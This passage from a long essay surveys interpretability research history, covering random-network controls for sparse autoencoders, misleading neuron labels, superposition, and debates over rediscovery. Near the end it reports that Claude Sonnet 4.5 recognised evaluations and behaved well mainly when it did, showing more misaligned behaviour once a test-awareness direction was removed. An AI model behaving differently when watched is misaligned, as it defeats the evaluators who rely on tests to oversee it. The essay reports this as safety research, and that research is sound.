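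0.8 × random direction + 0.6 × learned direction

where both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Training can still choose a large part of it, so calling this version random is generous. The result does show that directions can remain close to where they started and still earn good scores, which is reason enough to doubt that the scores prove an SAE has found the model's own features.

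Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE reconstructed 71% of the variation but found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type found 43%. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in real text, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

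Trained dictionaries do outperform random ones on some tests. On the "Mary" and "John" task, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues tried to control the circuit by changing a few SAE features, and a dictionary with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match items from different collections, including medical terms and formal mathematics. On the medical tasks, the trained features beat a random dictionary of the same size by 0.10 to 0.13 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. The two dictionaries had about the same number of active features on average, but 11% of the random features never activated in a calibration sample, which may have made the random dictionary a weaker baseline.

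*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) addresses a similar problem by giving each SAE feature a control that is active equally often. It chooses features using one set of texts and tests them on another. On its main measure, SAE features scored 0.46 and the controls 0.07, and SAE features scored higher in all four combinations of model and layer.

Benchmarks need testing too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial data to create SAEs with random weights, an SAE with shuffled directions, and a perfect SAE that contains the true features. A useful benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the random ones last.

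### A dead salmon and a hundred random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity. They had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some were bound to come out positive by chance. Méloux and colleagues (2025) use the story in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* to argue that every interpretability result needs a comparison with a network that lacks the supposed mechanism.

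They propose applying the same method to many random networks and calculating

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + all random networks)

If 4 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. If none do, p is 1/101, the lowest value possible with 100 networks.

Méloux and colleagues compared linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews on a trained BERT and on 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. The researchers had averaged the activations over each review, so even a random network could preserve information about which words the review contained, and a word like "terrible" helps a probe predict sentiment. For parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers beat the random networks.

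They also revisited evidence that language models contain a map of the world. Using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. Passing the vectors through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. The test confirmed that the later layers had learned something about geography, but also showed that much of the information was already in the word vectors.

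A researcher has to choose a random network that suits the question. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters. Keeping the word vectors and randomising the rest, as in the geography example, tests what the later layers add. Méloux and colleagues also suggest partly trained models and random rotations of the activations, some of which take very little compute. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

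A circuit can pass such a test and still be incomplete. If components A and B each copy the input and either one is enough to produce the output, a circuit with only A would pass, and so would a circuit with only B. An interchange intervention shows that the circuit with only B is incomplete, because setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the real network output 1, while the circuit outputs 0. The older causal methods are therefore still necessary after a comparison with random networks.

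### When something simpler works better

An SAE can beat every random control and still be less useful than an ordinary method. In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published *AxBench*, which compares methods on two tasks in Gemma 2 models. The tasks are detecting whether a text contains a concept and steering, which means altering the model so that it writes about the concept.

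For steering, the best method was simply to ask for the concept in the prompt. For detection, a very old idea did well:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

SAEs were not competitive on either task.

The following month, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, tested whether SAE features make better probes. They used 113 classification datasets and made the task harder by using few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. They had expected SAEs to help in these conditions. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

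In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on the safety task of recognising harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. Probes restricted to a few SAE features could fit the training data but did noticeably worse on new kinds of requests. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

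All three comparisons use concepts that someone has already named and labelled. This suits probes, which need labels, but doesn't test the main attraction of SAEs, that they might reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. An SAE that does worse than a probe on harmful requests might still do this. But a researcher who uses an SAE for discovery has no labels to check it against, so depends more on the interpretability scores that random networks and near-random dictionaries can also achieve.

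SAEs may have performed poorly at steering partly because researchers chose the wrong features. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model produce it. A single feature is rarely good at both. Researchers usually label features from the text that activates them, so a feature labelled "cooking" may activate on recipes without causing the model to write any. When Arad and colleagues filtered out features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and performed comparably to methods that learn from labelled examples. This weakens *AxBench*'s case against SAEs for steering, but does not affect its results on detection.

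The two sides of the dispute did not match the two communities. Nanda, who had done much to promote SAEs, co-wrote two of the negative reports, and Belinkov, a longtime organiser of BlackboxNLP, co-wrote the defence.

### How long the tests took

The random-network test reached SAEs sooner than it had reached saliency maps.

| Method | Early use | Early tests against randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps for image networks | 2013 | 2018, random weights and shuffled labels |
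| Probes for language networks | 2016 | 2018, random models; 2019, control tasks |
| SAEs for language models | 2023 | 2023, one-layer models; 2025, models up to 6.9 billion parameters |

The idea of testing against random models was never lost, since Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues' test as the model for their own, and Korznikov and colleagues echo the title of Adebayo's paper. But in the year between Bricken's reassuring result on one-layer networks and Heap's on larger ones, researchers scaled SAEs up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken's result may have made another check seem less urgent, even though the scores no longer distinguished trained models from random ones in the larger networks Heap tested.

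BlackboxNLP has tried to make such checks easier to publish. Its 2026 Reproducibility Challenge invites researchers to revisit published results with stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones, or to remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. They can also try new models, datasets or measures of success. The organisers welcome negative results and note that narrow studies often have nowhere to be published. Submissions were due on 31 July. The call cites *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* as a reason for concern and Arad and colleagues' steering paper as a reason for hope. It also cites two LessWrong posts, one co-written by Nanda.

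## What became of the warnings about naming neurons from examples?

The labels on SAE features come from a practice older than SAEs. To find out what a neuron does, a researcher runs a large collection of texts through the model, sorts the passages by the neuron's activation and reads the top ten or twenty. If they all mention ships, the researcher calls it "the ship neuron". The method is quick and needs no labelled data, but twenty passages out of a million are only 0.002% of the collection. The researcher also picks the name after seeing the examples, and people easily find a theme in a short list.

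NLP researchers had stronger evidence for some of the neurons they named. In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was positive. A threshold on that unit alone classified IMDb film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used every unit. When the researchers held the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews.

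Two studies from 2019, by overlapping teams, searched for neurons more systematically. Fahim Dalvi and colleagues trained linear probes on all of a network's neurons and ranked the neurons by the weights the probes gave them. Anthony Bau and colleagues trained several translation models separately and looked for neurons that behaved alike in all of them, since separate models would be unlikely to learn the same thing by accident. Both teams found that ablating top-ranked neurons did more damage than ablating low-ranked ones. Bau's team could also change the tense of a translation by altering a few activations, though it had less success with gender and number.

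### One BERT neuron, several meanings

In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google published *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which showed how badly a neuron's top examples can mislead. They ran sentences from four collections, including Quora questions, Wikipedia articles and books, through BERT. For each neuron they examined, they listed the sentences in each collection that activated it most and looked for a pattern. The list from one collection often had an obvious theme, but the list from another had a different one. Anyone who had used only one collection would have named the neuron with confidence. The same happened with directions that combined many neurons.

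An invented neuron shows how this can happen. Its activation is the sum of two signals, one for dates and one for speech.

| Sentence | Collection | Date | Speech | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The treaty was signed in 1648." | encyclopedia | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "The river flows north." | encyclopedia | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "'Get out,' she said." | novels | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "The house was cold." | novels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

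Suppose a neuron responds to both dates and dialogue. A researcher would call it a date neuron after studying it on encyclopedias, which contain little dialogue, but a dialogue neuron after studying it on novels, which contain few dates. Testing more sentences from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, because the name predicts the neuron's activity well there.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to this narrowness of ordinary text collections and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations, in which sentences from different collections occupy different regions. They distinguished among concepts that hold everywhere, concepts that hold only in a small region, and directions that mostly separate one collection from another. They advised testing a proposed meaning on several datasets.

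### Why would a neuron mix things?

The Circuits researchers also used more than top examples. In 2020 they gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in an image network detect curves. For instance, they tested the neurons on artificial curves at many angles, and they built a working curve detector by setting its weights by hand.

No single name fit other neurons. One in the same network, InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The Circuits researchers called such neurons polysemantic. Their leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with others.

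In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out when a network would do this, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their simplest network had to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter vector and then recover the list:

output = max(0, Wᵀ(Wx) + b)

With five features and a vector of two numbers, the network kept only the two most important features when the features occurred often. When they were rare, it kept all five, pointing them towards the corners of a pentagon.

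A simplified version of the pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so an active feature also adds 0.31 to each neighbour's reading and lowers the other two readings by 0.81. The network can remove the false readings by subtracting 0.31 and setting anything negative to zero.

| Active features | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
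| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The network correctly identifies a single active feature, but when features 1 and 3 are both active, it misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. If features are rare, this seldom happens, and storing all five is worth the occasional error.

The toy models replaced a vague suspicion with a precise mechanism and a condition under which to expect it. But Elhage and colleagues had built these networks with fewer neurons than features, so the experiments show that superposition can happen, not that it explains the cat-and-car neuron. A neuron can be polysemantic even when there are as many neurons as features. For example, if two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both features.

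Neither idea was new in 2020. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, neuroscientists were discussing neurons with several meanings in the 1960s, and Geoffrey Hinton considered what might produce them in artificial networks in the early 1980s. Machine learning researchers later spoke of entangled representations, in which each number mixes several causes of variation in the data, such as an object's shape and the lighting. They mostly tried to train new models that kept these causes separate. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee this separation from unlabelled data without assumptions about the model or the data. An SAE makes such an assumption, that only a few features are active at once.

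The closest precedent comes from NLP. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied word vectors, which give a word one fixed vector for all its uses. They argued that the vector for an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses:

tie ≈ α₁ × clothing + α₂ × drawn match + α₃ × knot

To recover the senses, Arora et al. learned about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space and described each word with at most five of them. An SAE has the same structure. But Arora's vectors mix senses because English uses the same word for them, while Elhage's networks mix features because they represent more features than they have dimensions. An activation inside a language model can also depend on the sentence, so it need not carry the clothing sense of "tie" when the word appears in a football report.

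### Letting a language model write the names

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in its feedforward networks, too many for people to name one by one. In 2023, a team at OpenAI that included Steven Bills and Nick Cammarata, one of the original Circuits researchers, used GPT-4 to explain them. They gave it passages that strongly activated a neuron, and it wrote a short explanation. Then, given only that explanation, it predicted the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The score measured how well the predictions tracked the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. More than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

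Scoring an explanation by its predictions was a clear improvement on naming a neuron from a list of examples. But an explanation can score well despite particular errors, and its score doesn't show whether the neuron affects the model's output. Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and colleagues tested for both problems in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, presented at BlackboxNLP that December. If a neuron's explanation is "names of months", the neuron should activate on every month and on nothing else, and swapping its activation between two inputs should change any output that depends on the month. Huang and colleagues applied these tests to OpenAI's explanations and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. They also found that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their explanations implied.

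A correctly named neuron could still fail the causal test if other components can take over its function, as the backup name movers did. The errors on inputs are harder to excuse. An explanation written from the strongest activations will miss what the neuron does on other inputs. Bolukbasi had exposed the same weakness by changing the dataset.

### "Already clean"

Many researchers turned to SAEs because they had given up on neurons. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up too soon. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

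His main example is the cat-and-car neuron, which he now thinks detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

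Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one thing and then extends to related things. One neuron started with "iy", then extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also re-examined the only published circuit that seemed to show superposition, in which a car feature spread into several dog neurons. If those neurons were storing the car feature, later neurons should recover it, but he found none that did.

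He says better architecture also helps. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been interpretable, but he judges 99% to 100% easy to interpret after changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. Anthropic had made an earlier architectural change in 2022, when it replaced the activation function in its language models. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, though the change may have hidden other features more deeply.

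The essay's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responds to ships when positive and cheese when negative has two poles with one job each. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

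The estimates over the years vary so much partly because researchers counted different things.

| Source | Model | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | ordinary models in the SoLU study | a person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | one-layer model | clarity on a 14-point rubric | median neuron scored 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | most generous automatic measure | 1.7% of neurons |
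| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | one main meaning | about 70% of 500 neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | one main job | about 90% of poles |

The two rows for GPT-2 XL are the fairest comparison, and sampling error on 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points either way. But they use different criteria. The 2023 team required an explanation to predict activations, while the later figure counts neurons with one main meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns that 1.7% and 90% are not like-for-like figures.

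### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports. He thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Potts, who had helped test OpenAI's explanations in 2023, considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

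Some of the loudest praise came from OpenAI employees, one of whom thought it might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, which is a reason to give less weight to the praise, but not to the evidence.

Nanda's objection about loose definitions seems the most serious. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all made in Italy. The example is meant to show that a seemingly unrelated set may have a hidden logic, but it also shows how easily a clever reader could invent one. Testing the neuron on Italian scooters and on shotguns made elsewhere would show whether it responds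 to things made in Italy.

Some of Cammarata's cases pass this kind of check. A neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words. This is better evidence than a shared theme, because the decoding could easily have shown something else. The V shape can also be used to make predictions about new images, though someone still has to decide whether a given photograph contains a V.

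Other critics doubt how much the names would explain. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, as Newsroom America also reports. Nanda worries that nobody could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, since one that looks harmless might contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. Both objections could hold even if every name in the audit were correct.

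Superposition may also remain in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it there but not in the neurons of the feedforward networks. She argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression more. In GPT-2 XL, for example, all 307,200 neurons write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. If she is right, clean neurons would be a reason to study neurons directly but not a reason to stop untangling the residual stream.

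### Does the audit answer the BERT warning?

A single percentage for a whole model can't by itself show whether the names would hold on a different collection of texts. The estimate also depends heavily on how many weak activations the auditor counts. Cammarata says that including them mostly adds related meanings. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he looked more closely at small samples, counting only strong activations, he found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. But the invented neuron for dates and speech responded equally strongly to both, so looking only at strong activations would not have revealed that its name was wrong.

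The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested its descriptions more strictly. It examined a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and used AI agents to write the descriptions. A judge model that read only a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a third test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

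The repair test partly provides the causal check that Huang and colleagues wanted. The other two show that a description captures something that activates the neuron, but they don't rule out other causes. Random text is an easy comparison, and a date label would pass it whenever most of the strongly activating passages contained dates. None of the three results comes from comparing one kind of text with another, as Bolukbasi advised. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions.

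Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite Bolukbasi's result as one reason researchers abandoned neurons. In work developed during an Anthropic fellowship, they examine what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts look unrelated, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron never mentions "John".

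In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is useful evidence against the most harmful kind of mixing, but the BERT neuron would probably have passed this test because its meanings appeared in different texts.

An outside group has begun to check the Goodfire results. Tigges and colleagues had found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect name, an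 explanation of a single prediction would have a great many parts. The group had yet to test the 90% figure itself when it published these results in late November.

The group's other finding is the closest to the BERT illusion. Goodfire's model is a mixture of experts, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts. Neurons in these experts look unusually selective, but each one receives only the tokens the router sends to its expert. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from how the tokens were sorted. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. A narrow slice of text is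 also less of a problem here than it was for BERT, because the router makes the same selection whenever the model runs, whereas the slice in BERT's case came from the researchers' choice of dataset.

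## What does the record of rediscovery say about research taste?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the most detailed case that his colleagues were repeating other people's work. In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, he wrote that interpretability researchers in AI safety had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. Most of these researchers worked in a handful of places and knew one another. He had often heard them advise junior researchers to dive into projects and not to focus much on reading, which he thought would make the community insular. A survey of interpretability methods he had helped write the year before had 21 subsections. Only one was about circuits, and the safety community had done a significant part of the work covered in only four.

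Casper's longest example was superposition. Machine learning researchers had studied much the same problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement", and the 2016 work on word senses had used the word "superposition". He thought Olah's team knew about the work on entanglement but had barely engaged with it in its 2017 and 2020 articles. Anthropic's 2022 paper on toy models discussed earlier work much more fully. One of his smaller complaints was that the paper on contrast-consistent search trained a probe without engaging with the literature on probing. Another was about Anthropic's 2022 activation function, which made neurons in the same layer compete. AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, had used a form of the same idea.

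NLP researchers complained more briefly, mostly in social media posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe later collected. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov called a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues important, but regretted that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics, including direct precedents and better baselines. The paper controlled language models through directions in their activations, not through circuits, so his complaint was about a community's reading habits rather than one method. Yoav Artzi said the ability described in another finding was probably not new, though he granted that current models probably had it in a much stronger form.

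Posts of a sentence or two are good evidence that people were annoyed, but weaker evidence that anyone had duplicated earlier work. Casper gave citations, so his cases could be checked, and several readers did so.

### Replies to Casper

One reader added that Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had worked on something close to causal scrubbing, but admitted to not having looked closely. Another argued for reading more because, if hundreds of people are already working on a question, someone who doesn't know their work is unlikely to find what they all missed.

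Others thought Casper had stretched his parallels. He had argued that circuit research depends on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. To explain a network, a researcher has to guess what algorithm it runs and then test the guess. Guessing the algorithm amounts to writing a program that fits the network's behaviour or structure, and computer scientists have long known that this fails to scale to large problems. A critic replied that the link was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinvention" was much too strong a word. The critic added that solving toy problems has often produced theories that later helped with real ones. Casper answered that toy work should at some point lead to competitive engineering, and that he saw no clear trend towards this after about six years of circuit research.

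The critic seems right about the word "reinvention". Casper's parallel gives a reason to expect circuit research to be difficult, but he named no result from program synthesis that circuit researchers had unknowingly reproduced. His comparison between deceptive models and trojans has a similar weakness. A trojan is a behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data, and that a particular cue triggers. Casper considered detecting deception almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans. A reader objected that a deceptive model need not behave very differently when it meets a cue, and that whether a model is deceptive depends on how it reasons.

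One reader voted against the post because reinventing and reframing can be valuable, and Casper asked for the best case for that view. Attribution patching provides a fairly good one, since it reframed an old gradient score as a prediction of a patch's effect, which researchers can check by running the patch.

New names also make earlier work harder to find, because people search by name. Someone who searched only for "superposition" in 2021 could easily have missed the 2019 proof about separating mixed causes, which appeared under the heading of disentanglement.

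### Borrowed, reached independently, or new

A team accused of rediscovery may have borrowed an old idea and cited it, reached the same idea independently, or known the older work and said little about it. The table sorts some of the main cases.

| Later work | Earlier work | Relation | What was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients for circuits, 2024 | the same method for inputs, 2017 | borrowed with credit | scores for connections inside the model |
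| Random-network tests of SAEs, 2025 | the same test for saliency maps, 2018 | borrowed with credit | evidence that average scores hide real differences |
| Attribution patching, 2023 | gradient scores for heads, 2019 | apparently independent | a forecast that a real patch can check |
| Constant normalisation factors, 2023 | relevance rules for transformers, 2022 | apparently independent | little |
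| Superposition, 2020 to 2022 | word senses, 2016, and entanglement, 2012 | known, with little credit at first | a mechanism and the conditions for it |
| Contrast-consistent search, 2022 | probing, from 2016 | little credit | a consistency rule for "yes" and "no" |
| Induction heads, 2022 | catalogues of single heads, 2019 | new | how pairs of heads work together |

Another person might classify some of the cases in the table differently. The table omits causal scrubbing because its similarity to causal abstraction doesn't show whether its inventors developed it independently. It also omits the many papers that nobody has accused of repeating earlier work, so it can't show how common rediscovery was.

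Still, only two of the seven cases look like independent rediscovery, and in one of those the newer version improved on the older. Just as many cases give earlier work too little credit. This wastes less of a team's effort than rediscovery does, since the team may already know the earlier work, but it misleads students who learn the history from the paper's references.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also see older ideas behind steering. After 2013, NLP researchers became fascinated by arithmetic on word vectors, such as

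king − man + woman ≈ queen

and Saphra and Wiegreffe find clear marks of this in steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They consider the debates repetitive as well as the methods. Both communities have argued over correlation and causation, over single features and complicated subnetworks, and over how powerful a mapping from activations to concepts may be.

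Repeating a debate can still be useful. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes can fail for similar reasons, so researchers could learn from the probing literature which test to run. But they couldn't have known from it how an SAE would score on an untrained model with 6.9 billion parameters.

### Two delays

If not reading earlier work had badly hurt the newcomers' research, faults in their methods should have gone unnoticed for a long time. The next table lists the year researchers took up each method, the year someone exposed a serious fault in it, and the similar lesson from earlier work.

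| Method | Early use | Fault exposed | Years between | Older lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | 2018 | 5 | |
| Attention as explanation | 2015 | 2019 | 4 | |
| Probes | 2016 | 2018 | 2 | |
| Causal tracing with noise | 2022 | 2023 | 1 | damaged inputs can mislead, 2018 |
| Attribution patching | 2023 | 2024 | 1 | gradients saturate, 2017 |
| SAEs for language models | 2023 | 2025 | 2 | try a random network, 2018 |
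| Learned mappings for causal abstraction | 2023 | 2025 | 2 | powerful probes can learn the task, 2019 |
| Neuron labels written by GPT-4 | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | top examples can mislead, 2021 |

Earlier lessons were rediscovered an average of 3.7 years after the first three methods were introduced and 1.2 years after the last five were. For the last five, the time from each lesson to its rediscovery totals 27 years, or more than five years each on average. Only six of those years can count as delay, because in the other 21 the newer method that the lesson applied to did not yet exist.

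This weakens the charge considerably, with some reservations. The figures are whole years, and deciding what counts as a serious fault takes judgement. Nanda reported some failures of attribution patching in the post that introduced it. The table also favours recent methods, because it includes only those whose faults someone has already found. A method from 2023 whose fault is found in 2028 would have a delay of five years, like saliency maps, but it can't appear in the table yet.

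The field had also grown, so many more people could test SAEs in 2024 than could test saliency maps in 2014, and they had a ready-made list of things to try. Given those advantages, two years is slow, especially since Anthropic had already run the random-network test on a small model. After negative results on SAEs came out, a forum commenter said the failure was no surprise and asked why it had taken so long for anyone to point it out.

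Both communities contributed to the improvement. Belinkov co-authored the paper that introduced causal tracing, and Geiger and Potts helped develop the learned mappings. The delays shortened as the two groups increasingly read and tested each other's methods.

### What "taste" meant

In 2022, Nanda distinguished mechanistic interpretability by its "research taste". Research taste is the judgement of which problems and evidence deserve effort. Researchers have to make this judgement before they have results, so a single experiment seldom proves such a judgement wrong.

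The study of "Mary" and "John" shows this taste. Wang and colleagues chose a task that a short rule can solve, in a model small enough to search, and tried to account for every important step. Someone with the habits of the attention dispute might have started with a classifier already in use and compared how faithfully several methods explained it. Both choices are defensible. Studying a simple task closely can produce an algorithm, though it may not matter outside the chosen sentences, while comparing methods produces results that other researchers can use but may never lead to an algorithm.

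Taste also shapes what researchers read. Casper heard colleagues divide the subject into mechanistic and "traditional" interpretability, and he thought they used the second term somewhat pejoratively. Researchers who think older work had the wrong aims have little reason to search it for warnings about methods. But those warnings still apply, because gradients saturate whether they are used to explain a model's output on a film review or to find a circuit.

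Shared taste has another drawback, which Casper described as correlated bets. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Anthropic's work often sets the community's agenda, and list a series of SAE papers that followed the company's promising 2023 results. If those researchers had chosen their methods independently, one disappointing method would have set the field back less.

In 2023, Casper mainly disagreed with his colleagues' taste over practical results. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), he said the field needed both basic science and engineering. If very capable AI might arrive soon, he wanted many people working on tools to evaluate it.

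### The turn to simple methods

Within a few years, Nanda had moved a long way in this direction. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. According to a summary by Wiblin, the interviewer, Nanda now thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead and saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking.

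Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from around the start of December 2025. The team's priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, to turn out well. It no longer aims to reverse engineer models completely. The team thinks each project should have a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help AGI turn out well, and a proxy task, which measures progress towards that goal on today's models. It recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only when those fail.

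The team based this partly on its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving them, judging progress by how accurately they reproduced activations for a given number of active features. Perfect reproduction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much a small improvement mattered. The team says it learned much more from practical tasks, such as the probing tests where SAEs did worse than hoped, though it still values SAEs for discovery.

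The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. It had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers then found a direction in the activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda stressed in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method had worked better than complex ones.

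The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work. If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right about where steering vectors come from, the new approach's showcase example relies on arithmetic that NLP researchers were doing with word vectors in 2013. The rule about simple methods was also familiar to NLP researchers, who had learned from control tasks to question what a probe's accuracy showed before treating it as a success. Google DeepMind does not claim that its ideas are unique, and credits both academics and safety researchers with helping it reach them.

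The meaning of taste changed between 2022 and 2025. In 2022, it distinguished mechanistic interpretability from neighbouring fields. In the 2025 post, the team says that the field's skills, tools and "tastes" transfer well to problems outside it, and that whether the new work still counts as mechanistic interpretability is the wrong question. The team thinks a habit of entertaining many hypotheses about a confusing behaviour and trying hard to refute them will transfer, but concedes that this habit is hardly unique to interpretability.

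### Objections to the turn

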